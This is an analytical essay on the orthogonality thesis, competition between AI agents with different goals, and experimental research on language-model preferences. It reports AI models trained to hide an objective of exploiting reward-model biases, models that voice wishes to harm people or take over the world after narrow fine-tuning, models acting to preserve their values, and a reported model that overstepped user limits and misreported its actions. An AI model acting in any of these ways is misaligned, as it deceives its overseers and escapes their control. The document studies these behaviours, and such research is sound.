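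*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a LessWrong post, argues that selection produces goals and beliefs together. It distinguishes a *revealed goal*, which an observer infers from seeing something persist or spread, from an *internal goal*, which the agent represents in its model of the world. Animals have the revealed goal of spreading their genes, but their internal goals are food, warmth or company. An agent's internal goals depend on what its model can express. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat and cold, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Every agent is also smaller than the world it lives in, so some concepts will be too large for even the most intelligent agent to represent.

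The post claims that this "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead". However, Bostrom had already allowed that a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a commenter pointed out that a concept's complexity can be treated as part of the goal's tractability. Any mind that could run a factory could also understand what a paperclip is. The post is more convincing when it argues that training links an AI's goals to its model of the world, because this affects which goals are likely. It describes this as encouraging for people who want to build safe AI, since it leaves fewer plausible kinds of agent. But the remaining agents are those that suit the training process, and some of them may have goals that are bad for us.

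### What designers could still choose

Wei Dai, who wrote about ontological crises in humans, doubted that the obliqueness thesis should change anyone's priorities. He thought giving machines the right values was as important as ever, as long as superintelligent machines don't all end up with the same values and we share, or ought to share, only some of the values they end up with.

Taylor disagreed because she thinks we would have less influence over the outcome. The machine would have to translate whatever we tried to pass on into its own terms, which would change it. She compares the situation to steering a boat in a current. You can't ignore the current, but you don't have to drift with it. She guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, on a scale from 0 (diagonality) to 90 (orthogonality), though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One reader guessed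 60.

Dai's point holds as long as learning doesn't fully determine a machine's goals and some of the goals it could end up with are much better for us than others. The strength of learning's influence affects how much effort people should put into shaping those goals. If that influence is nearly irresistible, people might do better to focus on modest improvements to their own thinking, as Taylor recommends. Dai replied that nobody can yet rule out a general method for carrying values from one ontology to another, and he would rather keep that option open.

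Another reply to Taylor is that even if evolution mixed goals with beliefs in every brain, an engineer could write a program that keeps them in separate files. The orthogonality thesis, as Arbital states it, requires only that such a design be possible. Evidence about brains can't refute that, and small programs with a separate goal already exist.

Taylor doubts whether the files would stay separate in a machine powerful enough to rewrite itself and search through billions of other programs. She accepts that someone could prove her wrong by working out a design that keeps them apart and is safe from daemons.

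## Does competition between agents favour some final goals over others?

Competition could narrow the range of final goals even if no agent changed its own. When birds eat the pale moths on a dark tree, most of the remaining moths are dark, although no moth has changed colour. Similarly, if agents with certain goals gain resources faster than the rest, those goals could become the only common ones.

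### Land on means that become ends

Taylor took the word "diagonality" from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks the only real goals are the means Bostrom expects almost every agent to seek, such as survival and resources. Land calls these "Omohundro drives", after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In a blog post quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), he writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that every final goal in nature began as something useful, which became so important to a creature that the creature wanted it for its own sake.

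Parental love fits this description, since parents who cared for their children left more descendants. Pollack finds it plausible that altruism, honour and loyalty arose in the same way. But a taste for sugar also began as a useful guide to food, and it is not an Omohundro drive. If final goals arise as exaggerations of useful ones, a very wide range of them is possible. Pollack adds that if nature has no purposes of its own, he is free to choose his, and he chooses human ones.

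Land's better argument is about which agents would win a competition. Taylor's *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024), a review of Land's collected blog posts, calls "Will-to-Think" probably his best essay against orthogonality. In it, Land changes the story of Gandhi and the pill. The new pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land would take it, because he trusts no guide to action more than intelligence. He expects some agents to take such pills and others to refuse, and asks, "Who's going to win?"

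An agent could take the pill without sharing Land's trust in intelligence. Suppose the pill would make a paperclip maximiser ten times as productive, but with a 30 per cent chance that it would stop wanting paperclips and make none. On average it would make 0.7 × 10 = 7 times as many paperclips, so it would accept. If it got the same offer ten times, it would accept for the same reason as long as it still wanted paperclips, and the chance that it wanted them at the end would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A machine with no rivals could wait until it found a safer way to become more intelligent, but one with rivals might not have time.

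This shows how competition could erode a goal that an agent had good reason to preserve, but not that the new goal would be intelligence. To support that further claim, Land argues that an advanced mind has to work on itself, and so would examine its goals as well as its methods. His evidence is that evolution failed to keep humans devoted to spreading their genes. Taylor does not think this rules out a paperclip maximiser, and notes that Yudkowsky uses the same evidence to argue that it is hard to give a mind the goal you intend.

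### The costs of a thin goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026 under the pen name lumpenspace, develops Land's view into an argument about which machines would survive. It accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality, but denies that a "thin" goal, such as making paperclips, would last in a machine that reflects on itself, rewrites itself and has rivals. Despite its title, the essay mostly addresses whether a strange goal would survive, not Yudkowsky's strong form, which concerns whether such a goal makes an agent harder to create.

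The essay argues that intelligence helps an animal in nearly every environment, while a shell or a claw helps in only one kind. Agents that value intelligence for its own sake should therefore displace agents that value something else. On this view, better machines will overrun a machine that fills space with copies of a single object, because that machine has stopped improving.

The essay lists five things a paperclip maximiser would have to do to keep its goal and win. A rival that wanted only to become more intelligent would have to do most of them too.

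| What the paperclip maximiser must do | Would the rival face the same cost? |
|---|---|
| Learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win | Yes |
| Keep the idea of a paperclip coherent as its ontology changes | Partly, because "intelligence" also needs a definition |
| Go on wanting paperclips after learning that it acquired this goal by accident | Yes, if its own goal also came from training |
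| Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable | Probably less often |
| Defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly | Yes |

The third disadvantage may be close to zero for both of them. Parents who learn why evolution favoured parental love seldom love their children less. The second and fourth are more promising for the essay's argument because they could hinder the paperclip maximiser more. The essay compares the second to a tax, since the machine would have to keep translating between basic physics and the human concept of a paperclip.

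Lumpenspace also uses human history as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. The urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Lumpenspace answers the possible objection that rockets and particle colliders are just elaborate ways of seeking status, like a peacock's tail, by saying that this is how a narrow drive turns into something much larger. But the physicists who build colliders still want good food and their friends' admiration. Intelligence has given them new goals without removing the old ones, and they never had a single goal to begin with.

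### A patient paperclip maximiser

The main reply to the essay is that a paperclip maximiser could do research and gather resources exactly as its rivals do, and make the paperclips later. Lumpenspace grants that an agent can pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but argues that competition also tests whether the agent's motives survive reflection and unexpected events. That claim concerns how minds change, and the success of intelligent agents in general doesn't support it.

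A patient paperclip maximiser might even do better than a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake. Suppose each could use its last spare resources for a larger computer or for defences, and the defences would do more to keep it alive. The rival would be tempted by the computer, while the paperclip maximiser would choose whichever left it in the stronger position. If competition favours any final goal here, it is survival or growth.

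Taylor expects agents with very different goals to agree for a long time about what to do. A friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both want to turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the Sun's energy and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would eventually disagree about how to use these resources, but perhaps not for millions of years.

Even a slight difference in growth could matter over such periods. Suppose that two populations of machines start out equal. One grows by 10.0 per cent a year, and the other by 9.9 per cent, because it turns a hundredth of each year's gains into paperclips. After t years, the slower population's share of the total is

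1 / (1 + (1.100 / 1.099)ᵗ).

This is about 29 per cent after 1,000 years and about 1 per cent after 5,000.

This happens only because the slower population loses resources every year. If it instead lost a tenth of its resources once, at the start, and then grew as fast as the other, it would hold about 47 per cent of the total forever. The size of the yearly loss matters too. A patient paperclip maximiser might have to do little more than store a definition of "paperclip" and occasionally update it. If this reduced its growth by one part in a billion, its share would take about 50 billion years to fall to 1 per cent, more than three times the age of the universe.

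Growth would also have to continue for long enough. If each population began with one kilogram of machinery and grew at these rates, together they would need more than all the ordinary matter in the observable universe in under 1,300 years, and the slower one would still have nearly a quarter of the total. In reality growth would slow much sooner, because nothing can spread faster than light. After that, the populations could grow only at each other's expense. A small disadvantage might still decide the outcome if they kept fighting, but not if they divided the territory and each could defend its part.

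Competition therefore penalises impatience more clearly than a desire for paperclips. A population that wanted prime heaps could also keep up if it put off building them, but the pebblesorters build heaps every day and would fall behind.

But a patient paperclip maximiser that could never safely stop competing would never make its paperclips, and an observer couldn't tell it from an agent that wanted only power. This is the best argument for lumpenspace's further claim, made in the discussion of the essay, that the distinction between instrumental and final goals eventually breaks down. Taylor suggested in the same discussion that the machine might pursue intelligence until near the end of the universe and then switch to paperclips. If it would switch when it got the chance, its final goal was still paperclips.

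### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano has examined a similar question about people competing with AIs that have their own goals. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that, whatever strategy such an AI uses to gain influence, people with similar resources could use a corresponding strategy to gain about as much. By influence he means things that are useful for many goals, such as money, land and computers. If people controlled 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI controlled 1 per cent, the people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each copying what it does. On average, they would end up with 99 per cent.

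If the assumption held for every goal, competition would tend to preserve each goal's starting share. It could fail for people because they need food, clean air and safety while they compete. An AI might start a war or release a disease that harmed people far more than itself, and people could not do the same without damaging what they were trying to protect. They might also have trouble telling their own AIs what they want in the distant future, while a paperclip maximiser would know what it wanted.

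These failures would put human goals at a disadvantage, but not the goal of making paperclips. A machine with a thin goal has little to protect until it starts making the things it wants. In this respect a thin goal would be an advantage, contrary to the essay's prediction.

### When one agent wins early

Competition can't remove an agent's goal once that agent has no rivals. A machine that wanted paperclips, for example, might gain a decisive lead and stop any rival from growing. An agent with nobody left to challenge it is called a *singleton*. Lumpenspace regards this possibility as the strongest objection to the essay.

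The essay replies that a singleton could not stop thinking, because it would need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage the solar system and control its descendants. Its goal might also drift, since real neural networks are messy physical systems. According to the essay, it is hard to believe that a machine could conquer everything and never notice that its goal was an accident of training.

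This shows that the winner would have to stay intelligent, but it could use that intelligence to guard its paperclips. It might also notice where its goal came from and not care. Drift is a more serious problem, especially if the singleton worked through billions of copies of itself. Copies that put their own growth ahead of making paperclips might spread, and selection would resume inside the singleton. But selection needs differences that copies pass on, and there would be very few of these if the singleton could check its copies and correct their errors.

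Taylor argues that Land's own work suggests how a singleton could form. Land describes a form of government that learns by imitating the way competition eliminates failures. Taylor points out that if a government did this well enough, a group that broke away would gain nothing, and the government might face no effective competition. Such a government could end the process that Land thinks has no limits.

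### Ants and locusts

One commenter on the essay said that ants are very successful because they are well suited to their particular environments. The commenter suggested that small programs that could copy themselves using almost no resources, and copy useful techniques from one another, might do even better. They could defeat much more intelligent agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

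That may be true, but natural selection favours whatever persists and multiplies. An agent can do both, as ants do, without being able to beat every other agent in a direct contest.

Another commenter argued that all thinking uses energy, so competition works against any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. So far, greater intelligence has often led to new sources of energy. Once there are no more to find, the most competitive machines might be "locusts", probes with just enough intelligence to spread through space and consume whatever they reach. One reader answered that humans, the species that thinks most, control most of the energy available on Earth. Taylor added that having more probes would not make up for a bad military strategy, so the winning side would need some very intelligent members. These are good replies as long as there are discoveries to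 make or clever enemies to outwit, but without either, selection might favour less intelligent machines.

### What would count against the essay

One reader who agreed with the essay had trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on. Lumpenspace does name five findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable AI models keep exactly the goals they were trained on through major changes of ontology.
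- Machines that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, and do not drift towards keeping their options open in general.
- Agents that aim at intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- A singleton secures a thin goal before selection can act. Lumpenspace says this would make the view much less comforting, even if it were right in the long run.

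The third finding is stronger than critics need. If patient agents with narrow goals did only as well as agents that aimed at intelligence, competition would give no reason to expect narrow goals to disappear. The findings about reflection and self-modification concern what happens inside a mind, so they could support the essay even if competition had no effect on goals.

### The goals that selection would favour

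If the argument from competition succeeds, the common final goals will be survival, growth, greater capability, and goals about the distant future held by agents willing to wait. None of these includes concern for people. Lumpenspace says a superintelligent machine might be dangerous, cold and indifferent to whether we survive, and denied, in reply to a commenter, having argued that peaceful coexistence was likely.

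Kindness could still help an agent compete while agents need one another's help, since others may prefer to deal with an agent that really cares about them. It becomes a disadvantage once one side can manage alone. A population of machines that used a hundredth of its yearly gains to look after people would grow at 9.9 per cent instead of 10, like the population that made paperclips early. The paperclip makers could grow at the full 10 per cent by postponing their paperclips for a few thousand years, but the machines looking after people could not postpone that care because people need to eat in the meantime.

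## What do trained AI models show about capability and goals?

Researchers have trained many AI models and can test what those models choose. The results are better evidence about which goals current training makes likely than about which goals are possible.

Most of the tests use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train them in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network processes a huge amount of text, and gradient descent makes it better at predicting the next word. It has to learn some chemistry to predict a chemistry textbook, and how kind and cruel people talk to predict a novel. Developers then train the network towards the behaviour they want. They may give it examples of good answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), or let it write its own answers and reward the better ones (*reinforcement learning*). The rewards often come from a *reward model*, a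 second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

No one writes down the model's final goal at either stage, so researchers have to infer its goals, if it has any, from its answers and from patterns inside the network.

### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference between them sometimes picks A every time. The descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so the team tested only a selection, concentrating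 on pairs that were hard to rank.

They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into about 84 per cent and 2 into about 98 per cent. Suppose that the fall in poverty has an average utility of 2 and the kayak has 1, and that both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the team did not use in the fitting, a utility function describes the model's preferences well.

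The fit improved with capability, which the team measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also partly predicted what models said in their own words. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

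This part of the result fits Jessica Taylor's view that preferences become more consistent as a mind improves, but it doesn't show that capable models have the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar lists of utilities, even when different companies had made them, and this finding does bear on the convergence thesis. The differences between models with neighbouring exam scores also shrank as the scores rose. The paper shows both trends in charts and doesn't reduce them to a single number.

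Another experiment in the same paper gives a sense of scale. The team told the model Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The correlation between its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Between Sanders and Donald Trump, it was 0.13.

The role-played politicians weaken the case for reading the main result as support for the convergence thesis. A short instruction was enough to make the same network, with the same abilities, express two almost unrelated sets of preferences. The preferences that had converged were those that models express when nobody asks them to play a part, and developers strongly influence those preferences.

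### Why the preferences might converge

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining on overlapping data is the cause. The models learned from much the same books and websites, and a better predictor would absorb more of what these have in common. If the pebblesorters trained language models on their own libraries, the best of those models might also agree with one another, but about which heaps are correct.

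Shared training methods could have the same effect. Most AI companies want a polite and helpful assistant, and they reward similar answers. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford the most training of this kind, so capability and similarity of preferences would rise together even if neither caused the other.

Some of the convergence could also arise because weaker models answer less consistently. Suppose the true preferences of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, however capable the models are. If half of the variation in each weak model's measured utilities is random noise, the measured correlation between two weak models will be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If noise accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in strong models, the measured correlation between two of them will be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The strong models would look much more alike even though their true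 preferences were no closer.

The best way to separate these explanations would be to train equally capable models on texts that express different values and see whether they still agreed. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They used profiles from United States census data to simulate an assembly of citizens, and fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match its votes. On questions not seen in training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open questions on which it named its own highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The fine-tuning therefore changed the model's preferences without greatly changing how often its answers followed them. This is easier to explain if the convergence comes from training than if it comes from intelligence itself, though Llama 3.1 8B is far from the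 most intelligent model.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. In other experiments, some models have acted to keep their current values, as goal preservation would predict.

### Do forced choices reveal what a model wants?

One of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody got this ratio by asking the model for it. The team fitted a curve of the form

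U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. If a is the same for both countries, a ratio of ten to one requires a difference in b of a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. So if the model responds only weakly to the number of lives, which makes a small, even a slight preference for one country becomes a large ratio.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing a choice had created the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score.

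Someone who doesn't care which of two mugs they get might still take the blue one every time, but that doesn't mean they would pay for it. GPT-4o's choices between lives in different countries could similarly be consistent without showing that it values some lives more than others. But a model may also have learned to say that all lives are equal without treating them equally in its decisions. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to observe the model making decisions that affect people in different countries, such as how to allocate aid.

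Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked the models to reply with an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation of average human answers across countries.

Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, with much better results. They translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long records of programming work. GPT-4o's utilities stayed very similar throughout. The two sets of results are compatible, because Mazeika's team always kept the forced choice. Their method seems to give a stable ranking of outcomes, but this doesn't show how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another, or whether it would act on the preference.

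The most capable models in *Utility Engineering* also date from 2024, so the trend may not continue in later ones.

### Giving a model an odd objective

If capability fixed a model's goals, developers could not give the same model very different ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have an objective that no developer would want. The model tried to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their biases, and it concealed this. Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. A model with this objective would add chocolate to a fish stew and give some other reason if asked why.

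*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a copy of this model that other researchers built from Llama 3.3 70B, the same network that had played Sanders and Trump. They trained it on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The finished model had 52 behaviours, all serving the hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (2026) trained models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model cares strongly about animals and withholds information from users who might harm them. Another grows more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. A third praises whatever researchers at the AI company Anthropic show it, but behaves normally with everyone else.

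A critic could object that these are only habits added to an ordinary assistant, whereas a paperclip maximiser would do everything for the sake of paperclips. That is a fair description of most of the 14 behaviours. The objective of pleasing reward models is closer to a final goal, because it could explain many different behaviours, including some that nobody had demonstrated. But even the model with this objective mostly answers questions as any assistant would.

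These experiments show that models with the same level of capability can have quite different dispositions. Researchers worked hard to produce those dispositions, so the results don't show that they are likely to arise by accident. The results also don't show that the dispositions would last, because nobody let the models learn about the world for years and then checked whether they had changed.

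### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Changing one of a model's dispositions can unintentionally change others. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm or kill people, or to take over the world. A model they fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers.

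Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depends on the questions. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the results were interesting, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The model therefore behaved normally most of the time, which isn't what one would expect of an agent with a single malevolent goal and no reason to hide it.

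The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. When the model trained on bad advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

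Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning. They gave the model no examples of bad answers, only a higher score when its own answers were wrong. A score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so they infer that general misconduct must be easy to reach through training, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Other researchers have found limits to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their runs. Both had more than 200 billion internal numbers, or parameters, and larger models generally changed more. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four of the models it tested. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so model size may explain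 why the two results differ.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last point when their general behaviour was still normal. A developer who stopped training there would get most of the change in coding without the wider misbehaviour.

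The two were much harder to separate when the training material was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned early in training. Some of this was bound to happen, because a test of general conduct includes questions about people's safety, which the medical training had taught the models to disregard. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no good way to learn it equally well with less harm to general conduct. So a narrow change is sometimes possible, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce one.

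### Why the misconduct spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and picked out the 1,000 that had become most active. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it would misbehave, and identified the ten that had the most control over misconduct. Strengthening the most powerful one, which they called the "toxic persona", made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

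On this account, pretraining teaches the model about many kinds of character. Somebody who quietly gives people dangerous code or bad medical advice is more likely to be malicious than kind, so training on such answers strengthens the features of a malicious character, whose opinions extend well beyond code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They traced these features to passages in a set of a million web documents, and the passages were often stories about villains and domination.

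*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the effects of the model's earlier training in good behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, which fits this explanation, though they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The main evidence against the erosion explanation is that Wang's team got just as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had much less good behaviour to lose.

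Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model does not take on an evil character as a whole. Before the bad training, they recorded a model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts and measured how far it was from the average activity for the training examples. The closer a prompt's activity was to that average, the worse the model behaved on the prompt after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were only told to be evil did not show this pattern. The researchers calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the network fitted best, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

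They also rewrote the training examples, turning medical advice into code and code into advice while keeping the content the same. This cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. If the content alone determined what sort of character the model adopted, changing the format should have had less effect.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the model misaligned and aligned again several times. Wang and colleagues had restored good conduct with 200 harmless examples, so it would be useful to check that result for the same effect.

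Both explanations could be true, since a model could contain features for malicious characters and use them more on prompts that resemble its training. Either way, training meant to change one behaviour often changes others.

Capability doesn't determine a model's goals. A short period of extra training can turn a helpful model into one that sometimes recommends bank robbery, while leaving most of its knowledge intact. A model's goals also don't change one at a time. A developer who changes a model's attitude to computer security may also change its attitude to human life, whereas Bostrom's graph has a single axis for goals, as if one could choose any point along it. These links between goals affect which goals are likely, but not which are possible. They seem to arise because a model trained on human writing picks up dispositions in the combinations that people write about, and more stories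 have villains who lie and kill than villains who write bad code but are otherwise kind.

### What happens when a model learns something new?

Training on insecure code changes a model's conduct, but two other results are closer to learning about the world. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as outdated names for birds, changed the identity it presented. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another, in which Afonin and colleagues put examples of bad advice into a prompt without further training. The models then gave misaligned answers to other questions between 2 and 17 per cent of the time when the advice concerned medicine or security, but never when the examples were insecure code.

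The bird names example fits Taylor's doubt that real minds keep their goals in a part that learning doesn't change. Fine-tuning adjusts whichever internal numbers reduce a model's errors, and some of those numbers may also affect how the model behaves.

But the models may not have changed any final goal. A model given old bird names, or a series of dangerous answers, may infer that it is supposed to write as a Victorian naturalist or a reckless doctor would. It would then be following the same rule as before: continue in whatever character seems to fit. None of these experiments shows a model ceasing to want something because it discovered a fact and thought about it.

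*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an objection to the method by Minder and colleagues, who argue that training only on narrow examples is an unrealistic substitute for how companies train their models, and that researchers should mix in ordinary material. Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers with incorrect ones and found that the degree of misalignment depended on the proportion that were incorrect.

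### Do more capable models behave better?

The evidence from language models is mixed on whether each generation of machines behaves better than the last, as the pebblesorters would expect it to. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, with some exceptions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were easier to corrupt.

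In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. This case goes against the pebblesorters. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

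The case refutes the rule that every gain in capability improves conduct. It is only weak evidence for the opposite rule, because the news reports give no test scores and OpenAI does not yet know what caused the decline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes one possible cause. The new model was less "lazy", meaning that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. If developers reward a model for getting past obstacles, it may learn to treat the need for permission as another obstacle. The decline would then result from what they rewarded, and an equally capable model trained differently might not show it.

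Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. But a weaker model might attack less often because it lacks the skill, so a rising rate of attacks doesn't by itself show that newer models care less about permission.

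The case also doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a strange final goal. It may have overstepped its limits to finish a user's task. It may have pursued whatever earned high scores in training, or it may have had no final goal, only a strong habit of continuing.

### From conduct to a final goal

Behaviour alone can't show which of these is right, just as Biko's heaps couldn't show whether he liked them. Researchers can try asking the model. *Introspection Adapters* trained a small addition to a language model that makes the model describe what it has learned to do, and tested it on the copy of Marks's model. The model's answers to 100 general questions described 16 of its 52 behaviours, including one that it had generalised to without direct training. None of the answers described the model as trying to get high scores from reward models.

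Perhaps the addition was not good enough to reveal the objective. It was trained on models with only one hidden behaviour each, so its training included no examples of a common purpose behind many behaviours. Or perhaps the model had no single objective to report, just 52 habits that looked like a plan to the people who designed them.

Changing the model's beliefs could help distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose researchers convince it that reward models have stopped giving extra marks for chocolate. If it wants high scores, it should leave the chocolate out of the stew, just as a worker whom aliens pay to make paperclips would stop if the aliens went bankrupt. If it has only a habit, or has come to want chocolate in recipes for its own sake, it should keep adding it. A model trained to hide its objective might also keep adding chocolate if it realised that the news was a test.
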